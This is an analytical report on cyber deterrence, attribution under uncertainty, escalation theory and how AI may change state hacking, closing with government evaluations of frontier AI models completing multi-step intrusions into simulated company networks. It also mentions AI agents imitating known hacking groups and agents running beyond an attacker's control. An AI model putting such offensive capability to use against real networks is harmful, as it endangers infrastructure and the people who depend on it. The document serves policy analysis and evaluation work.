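An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the harm it expects from any punishment beyond what it would receive if it held back. If the defender will blame a state for every attack whether or not it was responsible, that state has no reason to hold back.

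### Three suspects

In an invented example, states A, B and C commit 60, 30 and 10 percent of the attacks on a defender. The evidence points to the true culprit 70 percent of the time and to each of the other two 15 percent of the time. For simplicity, the example assumes no false alarms.

Suppose the evidence points to C. Out of 1,000 attacks, C commits 100, and 70 of those point to C. But so do 90 of A's 600 attacks and 45 of B's 300. C therefore committed only 70 of the 205 attacks that point to it, or 34 percent, and A, which committed 44 percent of them, is still the more likely attacker.

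| When the evidence points to C | Probability that C is guilty | Probability that A is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| A doubles its attacks | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Evidence is right only half the time | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The second row shows how A's aggression protects C. Suppose the defender punishes a suspect only when it is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty, and that A and B commit 60 and 30 attacks a year. C can raise its attacks from 10 a year to 19 before the evidence against it is strong enough for the defender to punish it. If A doubles its attacks to 120, C's limit rises to 32.

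Baliga and colleagues proved in general that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as much as before, and normally more. The attacks do not escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on each state's share of them. If all three states doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before. The link between attackers also narrows the gap between aggressive and cautious states, since the usual suspects face more retaliation and the others' attacks can be blamed on them. Wolitzky said in the MIT News article *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China.

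### When better evidence weakens deterrence

The bottom row of the table suggests that a defender should want the best evidence it can get. In the model, some improvements always help the defender: having fewer false alarms, detecting more attacks if it can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones, and detecting more attacks of every kind while identifying the culprits as accurately as before.

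Deterrence can suffer when the defender detects more attacks but cannot tell who committed them. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is always right. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is no longer conclusive, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so this increase also makes Iran less confident in its evidence against Israel. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both rivals attack at every opportunity.

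Gaining a source of conclusive evidence can also weaken a defender's deterrence. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea on good but imperfect evidence, then learns to detect a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack lacks the snippet, American officials become less sure that North Korea was responsible and less willing to act on the other evidence. In the paper's numerical example, the snippet appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks. The chance of retaliation without it falls from two-thirds to one-third, and North Korea raises its attack rate from 25 to 33 percent.

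The numbers in both examples were chosen to prove that the effect is possible, and nobody knows how common it is. The effect also requires attackers to know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) similarly assumes that, before acting, the attacker studies the defender's ability to detect and attribute attacks. A secret improvement in that ability can only help the defender, so a government may do well to say little about its forensic methods.

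### Committing to retaliate

So far the defender has decided how to respond only after an attack, when deterrence has already failed. A government can try to bind itself in advance, for example with a military doctrine that penalizes commanders who ignore it. Baliga and colleagues found that under the best such commitment, no attacker strikes more often than it would without one, and the defender retaliates more after some kinds of evidence but not all.

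In one example, the defender's evidence can be weak, middling or strong. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after middling or strong evidence, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. The defender does best by committing to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence, which leads the attacker to strike less often. Middling evidence is equally common whether or not anyone attacked, so punishing a suspect because of it deters nobody. This result counts against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory, and supports Diaz's advice to decide in advance how much confidence each response requires.

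In the model, a defender gains most by threatening the states that are easiest to deter, which are those whose attacks leave clear evidence or which are close to undecided about attacking. The 2018 US cyber strategy instead concentrated on Russia and China. The model also implies that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender is tempted to use the milder weapon whenever it is unsure who attacked. The model omits some serious dangers of harsh retaliation, including that it could make nuclear first use seem normal.

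A threat also requires the attacker to believe that the defender can carry it out. Defenders struggle to prove this in cyberspace, because revealing a weapon often makes it useless. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can only make claims about its strength, which its single potential attacker cannot check. Such claims can deter some attacks but never all, because if the attacker never struck, every alarm would be false and the defender would ignore them all, making it safe to attack.

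*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), the working paper behind that article, explains why the defender's claims cannot be fully honest. If attackers believed every claim of strength, weak defenders would claim to be strong too. Claims can still work if strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones sometimes do. In one numerical example, this lowers the probability of attack from 77 to 72 percent.

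In another example, the claims raise the probability of attack from 26 to 73 percent, but the defender ends up slightly better off because it punishes the innocent less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to profit from retaliating. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". This result depends on generous assumptions, since a strong defender in the example recovers 90 percent of its loss by retaliating, which no government could expect after an attack on its hospitals.

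### False flags and catalytic escalation

Attackers can also forge the evidence in a false-flag operation, posing as another attacker to escape blame. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The US National Security Agency reported that Russian hackers had also used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East.

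Baliga and colleagues extended their model to let one attacker imitate the others. The attacker prefers to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. In the three-suspect example, if C makes all its attacks look like A's and the evidence points to A, the probability of guilt is still 0.74 for A and only 0.18 for C. If C imitates B instead and the evidence points to B, the probabilities are 0.53 for B and 0.25 for C. C is therefore safer imitating A, the more aggressive state.

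The forgery also helps A. It lowers the probability that A is guilty, given evidence against it, from 88 percent to 74 percent, so a defender that requires 80 percent before punishing no longer does so. Baliga and colleagues think something similar explains American reluctance to retaliate for hacking that investigators traced to China. China's reputation makes it an attractive state to imitate, so China can readily deny an attack by saying that someone else imitated it.

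In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two rivals into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none did. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that such a plot is more plausible now that deception is easier. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry said the story was fictitious, and no conflict followed. The article also describes a "double-sided" version, in which the third party attacks both rivals and leads each to blame the other. Its examples of AI starting a war in these ways are hypothetical.

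Baliga has drawn a similar warning from his own work. In *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), he told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to fake a Chinese hack. But attackers in the published model do not have this motive, because they care only about their own gains and punishments and get nothing from seeing someone else punished.

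The model suggests a limit on provocation, because forgery becomes less effective as it becomes more common. If C framed A in 300 attacks instead of 100, the probability that A was guilty, given evidence against it, would be only 0.55. A provocateur would have to forge rarely and choose a moment when the two rivals already expected the worst of each other. This limit depends on the defender weighing evidence calmly. Modern War Institute's article argues that leaders in a crisis are more likely to assume hostile intent and skip careful checks, and if so, a single forgery could be enough.

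### What AI could change

AI could alter most of the quantities in the model, some of them in either direction.

| Quantity in the model | Likely effect of AI | Result for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' gain, relative to the cost of punishment | Up if attacking gets easier, down if AI helps defenders more | Weaker if the gain rises, stronger if it falls |
| Share of attacks detected | Up | Stronger, unless the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute |
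| Accuracy of identification | Uncertain | Usually stronger if accuracy rises |
| Ease of imitating another attacker | Up | Probably weaker |
| Mild ways to retaliate | More of them | Possibly weaker |

The top row matters most, because a change in one attacker's gain affects all the others. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that AI has sharply cut the cost of attacking. In its model, AI makes attacks stronger and existing defenses less effective. An article in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite for conflict between states. It reasons that large organizations have the most data for defensive AI to learn from, so automation should help them more than it helps the state hackers who target them. AI would then calm cyber conflict between states, although frustrated attackers might take bigger risks. The two positions are partly compatible. If AI mainly helps weaker groups attack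 poorly defended targets, established powers could still benefit, because each would attract less suspicion when more suspects are active.

Detection depends partly on pooling warnings. In Bono's model, a single defender has to protect many points of entry, and the attacker gains an advantage as the defender spreads its effort thinner. The advantage disappears if a warning at one point fully informs detection at all the others. Outside the formal model, Bono also argues that separate organizations will share too few warnings, since each bears the burden of sharing while everyone benefits. Pooled warnings would also need to help identify the culprits, or the defenders could end up like Iran in the example above.

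*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make attackers easier or harder to identify. The case that AI will make attackers easier to imitate is stronger. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate known state hacking groups on test networks, and concluded that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

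The last row is an inference from the result about milder weapons. If AI gives governments many small ways to retaliate, they may use them when they are unsure who attacked, where they would once have chosen between a serious response and none. This would weaken deterrence if attackers expected only small punishments. It might still make mistaken retaliation less dangerous, but mistaken retaliation appears in the model only as a fixed loss to the defender.

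### What the model leaves out

Every attack in the basic model does the same damage, so an attacker has no threshold to stay below. Baliga and colleagues ask, without answering, whether a defender facing attacks of different sizes would threaten retaliation only for the largest and tolerate constant small intrusions. If so, AI that made small intrusions easier would lead to more of them, even with perfect attribution.

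The model also assumes that the defender would want to punish a culprit it was sure of. The Stimson Center (2025) regards cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve, and the response to the seizure of Crimea supports that view. Better evidence does little to move a government that does not want to act. The model also leaves out the allies whom the defender must persuade and the months that an investigation can take.

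The defender in the model only retaliates, and the states it hits never strike back. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if they did, uncertainty about who hit them could limit escalation. If state A wrongly retaliates against state C and C works out who hit it, C may hit back and spread the conflict. If C cannot tell, it may do nothing, and its ignorance acts as what they call a "firewall" against wider escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also lists the deniability of proxies as a possible limit on escalation, though on balance it rates AI in smaller conflicts as somewhat likely to raise the risk of war between great powers. Where deniability does limit escalation, AI that improves attribution could deter more attacks but also make the remaining mistakes more dangerous.

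## Escalation theories and the record of conflict before AI

Cyber conflict has spread much less than early writers predicted. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarizes decades of research in two findings: the predicted death and destruction did not come, and digital conflict does not usually lead to escalation. Researchers disagree about why. AI could remove the restraint if states hold back because hacking is slow and difficult, but it may change much less if they fear the response or have tacitly agreed on limits.

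### Why hacking is a poor tool of escalation

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan traced the restraint to the weapon itself. A government that wants to answer one attack with a larger one runs into four difficulties:

- It may have nothing ready. A hack works against a particular network, and getting into that network can take months.
- If it does have something ready, it cannot be sure what the hack will do, and the effect is usually limited.
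- An attack can give away the break-in behind it, so the government may lose a source of intelligence and a method it hoped to use again.
- Replying with bombs or missiles is rarely worth the danger, because most hacks do too little damage to justify it.

AI would probably ease some of these difficulties more than others. If it finds software flaws quickly, a government is more likely to have an operation ready and loses less if that operation is exposed. But a victim has no more reason than before to reply with missiles unless the hacks also become more destructive. AI could therefore make exchanges of hacking faster and more frequent without leading to physical conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also raises the possibility that easier cyberattacks would become a more attractive way to retaliate, which could keep escalation within cyberspace.

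Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, has since gone further, arguing in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it. According to a reader's summary of *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, her book with Shawn Lonergan, doubtful attribution and short-lived effects leave rivals room to step back. The usual example is June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked Iranian computer systems. Trump said he stopped the strikes because they would have killed about 150 people, so he might have called them off even without a cyber option.

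Many quiet exchanges of hacking are even weaker evidence that hacking calms conflict. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* says scholars agree that such a crisis involves a major national stake, a higher chance of war and time pressure. If two governments were never close to war, staying at peace while they hacked each other does not show that hacking kept the peace.

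The political scientist Austin Carson explained restraint differently in *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of covert military intervention. He argued that rivals can use secrecy to keep a war limited, even when each knows what the other is doing. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots flying aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings secretly fought American pilots. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet because public knowledge might have led to demands for war with the Soviet Union. Moscow did not want its role made public either.

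Governments can keep this kind of silence only if few outsiders know about the attack. Private security companies already publish evidence of state hacking, and AI companies can add evidence from their own records. If AI makes covert operations easier for outsiders to detect, governments may find it harder to ignore an attack they would rather not answer. But exposure does not force a military response. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia and answered with sanctions and criminal charges.

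### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher, thinks cyber conflict has stayed mild mainly because hacking is hard to do well. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits flaws in a system that someone else built and turns the system against its owner. Subversion is cheaper and less risky than force, but it limits the attacker's speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's hold over the system and over what the attack does.

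Improving the speed, scale or control of a hacking operation tends to worsen the other two. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. Breaking into more systems raises the risk that a victim notices. If hackers work carefully to avoid both problems, they may take years, as the makers of Stuxnet did.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, using forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with 23 people. He chose Ukraine because Russian hackers had unusual advantages there, including a shared language, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and Russian technology in many industrial plants. He attributes four of the five operations to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

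| Operation | Preparation | Main effect | Limits and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Ukraine undid the damage within 20 hours, and the election went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Power returned within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blacked out part of Kyiv | Power returned in 75 minutes |
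| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cut its GDP by about 0.5 percent | The malware reached 65 countries and hit Russia's state oil company |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Hit about 200 targets | Most victims were in Russia |

None of the five changed Ukraine's policy of moving closer to the European Union. Maschmeyer also found no sign that Russia had timed them to support its diplomacy or its military operations.

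The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit is the best evidence for the trilemma, because the two used largely the same code. The hackers made BadRabbit's encryption reversible and stopped the malware from spreading automatically, but they took twice as long and affected far fewer computers. The 2016 blackout fits less well, because it took a year longer to prepare than the 2015 blackout and achieved less. Maschmeyer counts it as more intense because the malware could in theory have damaged equipment, but the extra year produced no more actual harm or control. Five operations are also too few to establish a general law, and an analyst can attribute almost any failed hack to a lack of speed, intensity or control.

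#### What AI would relax

The clearest gain from AI would be speed. Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm took about five months from its first phishing emails to reach the systems that control the machinery, and another 14 months to learn how to operate them. AI agents that write code and interpret technical documents could shorten both stages. They would have less effect on delays that the hackers cannot control, such as waiting for an employee to open an infected attachment.

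AI could improve or weaken attackers' control over their operations. In 2016 Sandworm failed to notice that the substation's equipment reversed network addresses, so some of its commands were nonsense. A good AI tool might have caught the error. NotPetya's makers could not predict how it would spread through hundreds of thousands of computers they had never examined. AI agents might choose each target more carefully than a self-spreading program can. But *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that attackers may hand decisions to agents because they are fast and numerous, even if the agents are unreliable, which would cause more accidents.

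The intensity of a cyberattack depends heavily on the victim. Ukrainian power workers ended both blackouts by switching to manual control, which no hacker could prevent remotely. The same study points out that organizations adopting AI may remove manual controls or let their staff forget how to use them. The victim's use of AI would then make an attack more harmful, even if the hackers were no better than before.

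Some practitioners think the trilemma was never a law. Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*, argues from 20 years in American military hacking that it reflects how Cyber Command organizes its people. The command has roughly 6,200 people in 135 teams, but by his account only a few dozen can build and adapt tools during an operation, and these few can achieve speed, intensity and control together. He proposes putting their methods into AI agents that less skilled colleagues could use, with 30 minutes or less as the standard for a crisis.

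Neslony argues from experience rather than data, and most of his examples involve helping American forces, such as locating a hostage before a rescue. He accepts that high-end operations against well-protected targets, like Stuxnet or the Ukrainian blackouts, can take months or years. He and Maschmeyer therefore disagree less than they first appear to about sabotage meant to pressure another state.

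The trilemma also affects when leaders turn to hacking. Maschmeyer (2022), replying to a critique by Healey (2022), wrote that cyber operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as a goal becomes more important and urgent. On this view, hacking is least useful in the middle of a crisis. If AI cut the preparation time from months to days, leaders could use hacking in crises where it is now too slow.

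### Constant contact and persistent engagement

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states should not rely mainly on deterrence to deal with cyberattacks. In their view, computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, so a state that waits for an attack and then threatens punishment will steadily lose ground. They say states gain through many small intrusions that add up, each well short of an armed attack. They expect continuous hacking but little escalation, because rivals can get much of what they want without escalating.

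The United States adopted a similar approach before the book appeared. Cyber Command's April 2018 vision statement called for "persistent action" to keep the upper hand, according to a Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen (2019). Under this policy, known as persistent engagement, American hackers continually watch and disrupt rivals. A related policy, "defend forward", lets them do this inside foreign networks before an attack reaches the United States.

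An early example came around the 2018 midterm elections, when Cyber Command reportedly blocked the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran covert influence campaigns (Borghard 2019, *What a U.S. Operation Against Russian Trolls Predicts About Escalation in Cyberspace*). It had apparently already warned Russian operatives not to interfere. Russia did not visibly escalate, which is what persistence theorists would expect. But briefly blocking one company's access did little harm, so Borghard and Lonergan's theory explains the outcome equally well.

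Persistence theorists say rivals have developed an "agreed competition" with unspoken rules that keep it mild. Maschmeyer thinks the trilemma is a likelier explanation, because states that cannot reliably do much damage do not need rules to stop them. In *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021), he argues that the American shift to persistent engagement overestimates the threat. He also fears the policy could lead rivals to take bigger risks by giving up control to cause more harm.

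AI's likely effect depends on why attacks between rivals have stayed mild. If rivals follow unspoken rules, AI should increase the pace of hacking, but the limits should hold. If they lack the ability to do more, AI could remove the main restraint. Gannon and colleagues found that Russia intervened less intensely against NATO members, which suggests a third possibility, that states hold back because they fear retaliation. AI would not remove that fear. All three causes may operate at once, and a record of mild attacks is not enough to tell them apart.

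AI might also make constant contact less necessary. States now break into a rival's power grid in peacetime partly because they could not do so quickly in a crisis. A rival that finds the intrusion may see it as preparation for war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that if AI makes break-ins faster, attackers have less reason to place malware in advance. That would remove one source of alarm, but the rival would also get less warning of a real attack.

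### What the incident data show

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness created the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute dataset to replace speculation about cyberwar with a count of incidents. They started with pairs of states that scholars classify as rivals, then searched news stories, government statements and security companies' reports for hacks by one government against the other. They coded each hack by type, target and severity.

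Valeriano and Maness found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011, with about 110 incidents grouped into 45 disputes. Later versions of the data cover 2000 to 2020 and contain more than 400 incidents, none of which is known to have started a war. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Valeriano, Jensen and Maness examined 192 operations between 2000 and 2014 and found that only 11, or about 6 percent, were followed by a concession from the target. This supports the view that hacking is a weak instrument of coercion, but it is less informative about espionage.

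Secrecy causes the largest gap in the data. An operation is counted only if someone discovers it, makes it public and connects it to a government. The data also leave out most states that are not rivals, and they probably undercount American and allied operations, because Western companies produce much of the public reporting and tend to write about Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

These omissions bias estimates of escalation risk in both directions. If many secret hacks led to no escalation, the average hack is less risky than it appears from the data. But governments can also retaliate in secret, so what was recorded as one unanswered attack may have been part of a long exchange.

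In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied whether hacking affects fighting once a war has begun. They compiled daily records of 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 military operations by both sides in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016, and tested whether a rise in either predicted a change in the other over the following days. Cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

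The study's count also consists largely of public disruption and propaganda, such as attacks that make websites unavailable. It would miss a secret hack that gave an artillery unit the enemy's position, although that kind of hack might matter more on the battlefield. The study covers two wars already in progress, so it tests whether hacking can change the course of fighting, not whether it would start a war between states at peace.

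Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of the earlier findings. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, note that Russia opened it with cyberattacks meant to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy systems. The attacks were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers then turned mostly to gathering intelligence and to information warfare. This fits the earlier findings, though the attackers may have had too little notice of the invasion to prepare.

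The record also shows little escalation partly because it covers a calm period. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of hacking depends on relations between the states involved. They treat the years since the Cold War ended in 1991 as relatively stable, and in that time hacking has often relieved pressure by giving leaders nonlethal options. In a severe crisis the effect could reverse. A defender who expects an attack can often block it, so each side gains by hacking first, which makes the crisis less stable.

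There is little evidence about crises of that kind. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) chose a confrontation between the United States and China as the case most likely to show whether hacking creates new risks of escalation. The two countries had not had a military crisis since both acquired serious offensive cyber forces, so there was no record to check. War games can fill part of the gap, but their players do not face real consequences.

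AI could increase or reduce the pressure to strike first. If defenders use it to find and fix flaws quickly, attackers may feel they must use their access before they lose it, but if AI gives attackers a steady supply of new ways in, they can wait. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists both effects without deciding between them. It also notes that leaders may be more willing to use hacking when escalation is already likely, because hacking has a reputation for being safe.

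### Whether more attacks would mean more risk

Even if the theories of restraint are right and each hack is unlikely to lead to war, AI could raise the total risk by increasing the number of hacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes this argument on the grounds that more attacks raise the chance that one or a few will cross the threshold by accident.

There is an economic reason to expect more attempts to break into networks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that when AI makes an attempt very cheap, the attempt is worth making even if its chance of success is a tiny fraction of a good human team's. The paper makes this point about scientific research, but the reasoning also applies to network intrusions.

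The total risk of a military response is one minus the chance that no attack provokes one. With 10 attacks that each carry a 1 percent risk, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. With 200 attacks at 0.2 percent each, it is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 percent. Each attack carries one-fifth the risk, but the total more than triples because there are 20 times as many attacks. To keep the total at 10 percent with 200 attacks, AI would have to cut the risk of each to about 0.05 percent.

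This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. But real attacks share a political climate, and their victims remember earlier ones. The last two rows of the table use invented numbers to show how much dependence between attacks can change the result.

| Number of attacks | Risk from each attack | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
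| 10 | 1 percent, independent | 10 percent |
| 200 | 0.2 percent, independent | 33 percent |
| 200, all in one year | 2 percent if the year is tense, which has a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise zero | 10 percent |
| 200 | Rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 percent as the victim loses patience | 55 percent |

In the third row, the average risk per attack is still 0.2 percent, but nearly all the danger comes from hacking in a tense year. An attacker could avoid most of that danger by stopping when relations worsened, unless its AI agents were already running beyond its control. The fourth row represents a victim that adds small injuries together, as NATO has said it might. The risk per attack could also fall over time if victims became used to constant attacks, or if frequent attacks made it clearer which ones bring retaliation.

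The incident data only loosely limit how high the risk of war per incident could be. If each of 400 independent incidents had carried a 1 percent chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been less than 2 percent, so an average risk that high looks unlikely. But if the risk had been 0.2 percent, the chance of no war would have been about 45 percent. Two decades without a war started by hacking are thus compatible with a risk per attack close to zero, but also with one that would become serious if AI multiplied the number of attacks.

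The kind of attack matters as much as the number. If AI mostly adds phishing emails and attempts to steal documents, the extra attacks may add almost nothing to the risk of war. If it adds attempts to interfere with power stations, even a small increase could be dangerous. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, expect AI agents to give smaller states capabilities that only the best-funded attackers have now. They leave open whether this will bring more low-level skirmishes or destabilizing conflicts among major powers.

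### Whether AI-enabled hacking could rival physical force

Bahrami and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI is bringing cyber operations close to the power of physical weapons, which would undermine the view that hacking is too weak to escalate. They accept the trilemma as a description of the past but attribute it to the limits of human teams. An AI system, they say, could maintain many break-ins at once, adapt when a target changes its software and replace any method that defenders discover. They leave open whether this would end the trilemma or only soften it.

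Hacking usually does temporary harm because the victim can restart machines and restore data. Their central idea is that if AI causes new failures faster than people can repair the old ones, the damage accumulates, and losing a power grid for weeks could be as harmful as having it bombed. They add that AI agents could secretly corrupt backups, so that the victim restores a damaged system.

The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 shows how hard it would be to sustain an outage by hacking. The hackers disconnected about 30 substations, and power returned within six hours. To keep that many down at that rate of repair, they would have had to disconnect another 30 every six hours, or 120 a day, and find new ways in as the operators closed the old ones. Further hacking would have achieved nothing once the operators had switched to manual control, so attack speed matters most where victims have no manual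 alternative.

The argument is more convincing where a hack destroys equipment. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers used a cyberattack to wreck a 27-ton generator. Very large transformers take 18 months to three years to replace, so an attacker who could destroy them would not need to keep attacking. The attacker must first gain enough access and control to break the machine, which Sandworm failed to do in 2016. AI might help an attacker do this, but speed alone would not be enough.

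Their best evidence is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. One disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 gas stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70 percent in December 2023, after Iran had two years to improve its defenses. In June 2022 hackers caused a spill of molten steel at a mill, apparently after checking the factory's cameras to make sure nobody was in the way. These operations combined intensity with careful control, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the trilemma, although they may have taken years to prepare.

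It is much less clear that AI made the hacks possible. Bahrami and colleagues infer that AI played a role from the difficulty of maintaining access to so many systems at once, and from Israel's known use of AI in intelligence and targeting. Neither is evidence that AI ran the hacks. The first gas station attack and the steel mill attack came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that a skilled state could carry out such attacks with the tools it already had.

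The attacks also did not clearly coerce Iran. Bahrami and colleagues report no confirmed change in Iranian behavior. In June 2025 hackers struck an Iranian bank and destroyed about $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange, but Israel had begun bombing Iran several days earlier, so the hacking accompanied physical force rather than replacing it. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that no complete AI-enabled campaign of the strategic kind they describe is publicly known.

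Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and speed up recovery. Bahrami and colleagues think attackers have the advantage for now, because they need only one way in and can deploy new tools without the checks that slow down a utility company. The advantage could be temporary, and it will be different against a large bank than against a small water company.

If they are right about the damage, AI would also make hacking less suitable for coercion below the threshold of war. Under the "scale and effects" test, a cyberattack that destroyed a region's power supply could count as an armed attack, and the victim would have a stronger reason to retaliate with missiles than it has after a six-hour blackout. A state that wanted to avoid war would have to use less than its full capability and trust its AI agents to stop where it told them to.

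## Controlled tests of AI hacking and AI persuasion

If AI makes coercion below the threshold of war cheaper, the savings should appear first in controlled tests, where researchers can count successes and measure costs. In 2026, AI agents broke into a test network much sooner than its builders had expected, and each attempt cost a few hundred dollars or less. Persuasion experiments have found that chatbots can change political opinions, but the participants had agreed to talk to one.

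### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, measures hacking skill in two ways. In short exercises, a model must exploit one weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cyber ranges, which imitate an organization's network, are closer to a real attack. The model must find out what is on the network, take over one machine after another, and use what it learns over dozens of steps until it controls the target system.

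AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model, made by the American company Anthropic, succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10, though luck could explain the difference with so few attempts. But the later version completed AISI's simulated network for industrial equipment, where the earlier one had got stuck in the ordinary computers that lead to the machinery.

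Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no route that the designers planted for the model to find. AISI spent five months designing and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and must gain administrative control of the research division's computers.

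Two OpenAI models did this in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These samples are small, since a model that fails one run in five would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7 percent of the time. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

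GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60 percent less. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a human specialist's work.

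These sums cover only the use of the model. An intelligence service would also have to pay for choosing a target, hiding where the attack comes from and interpreting what it finds. There is also no reliable figure for what the same work costs when people do it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by six orders of magnitude, the difference between a thousand dollars and a billion. The tests are therefore much clearer evidence that AI hacking is getting cheaper than of how much a state would save by using it.

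A test network might be easier to hack than it looks, so evidence from real software is a useful check. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model discovered and exploited several flaws unknown to the software's makers, some of them in widely used programs and mobile devices. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed these flaws. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per unit of text.

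### From a test range to a defended network

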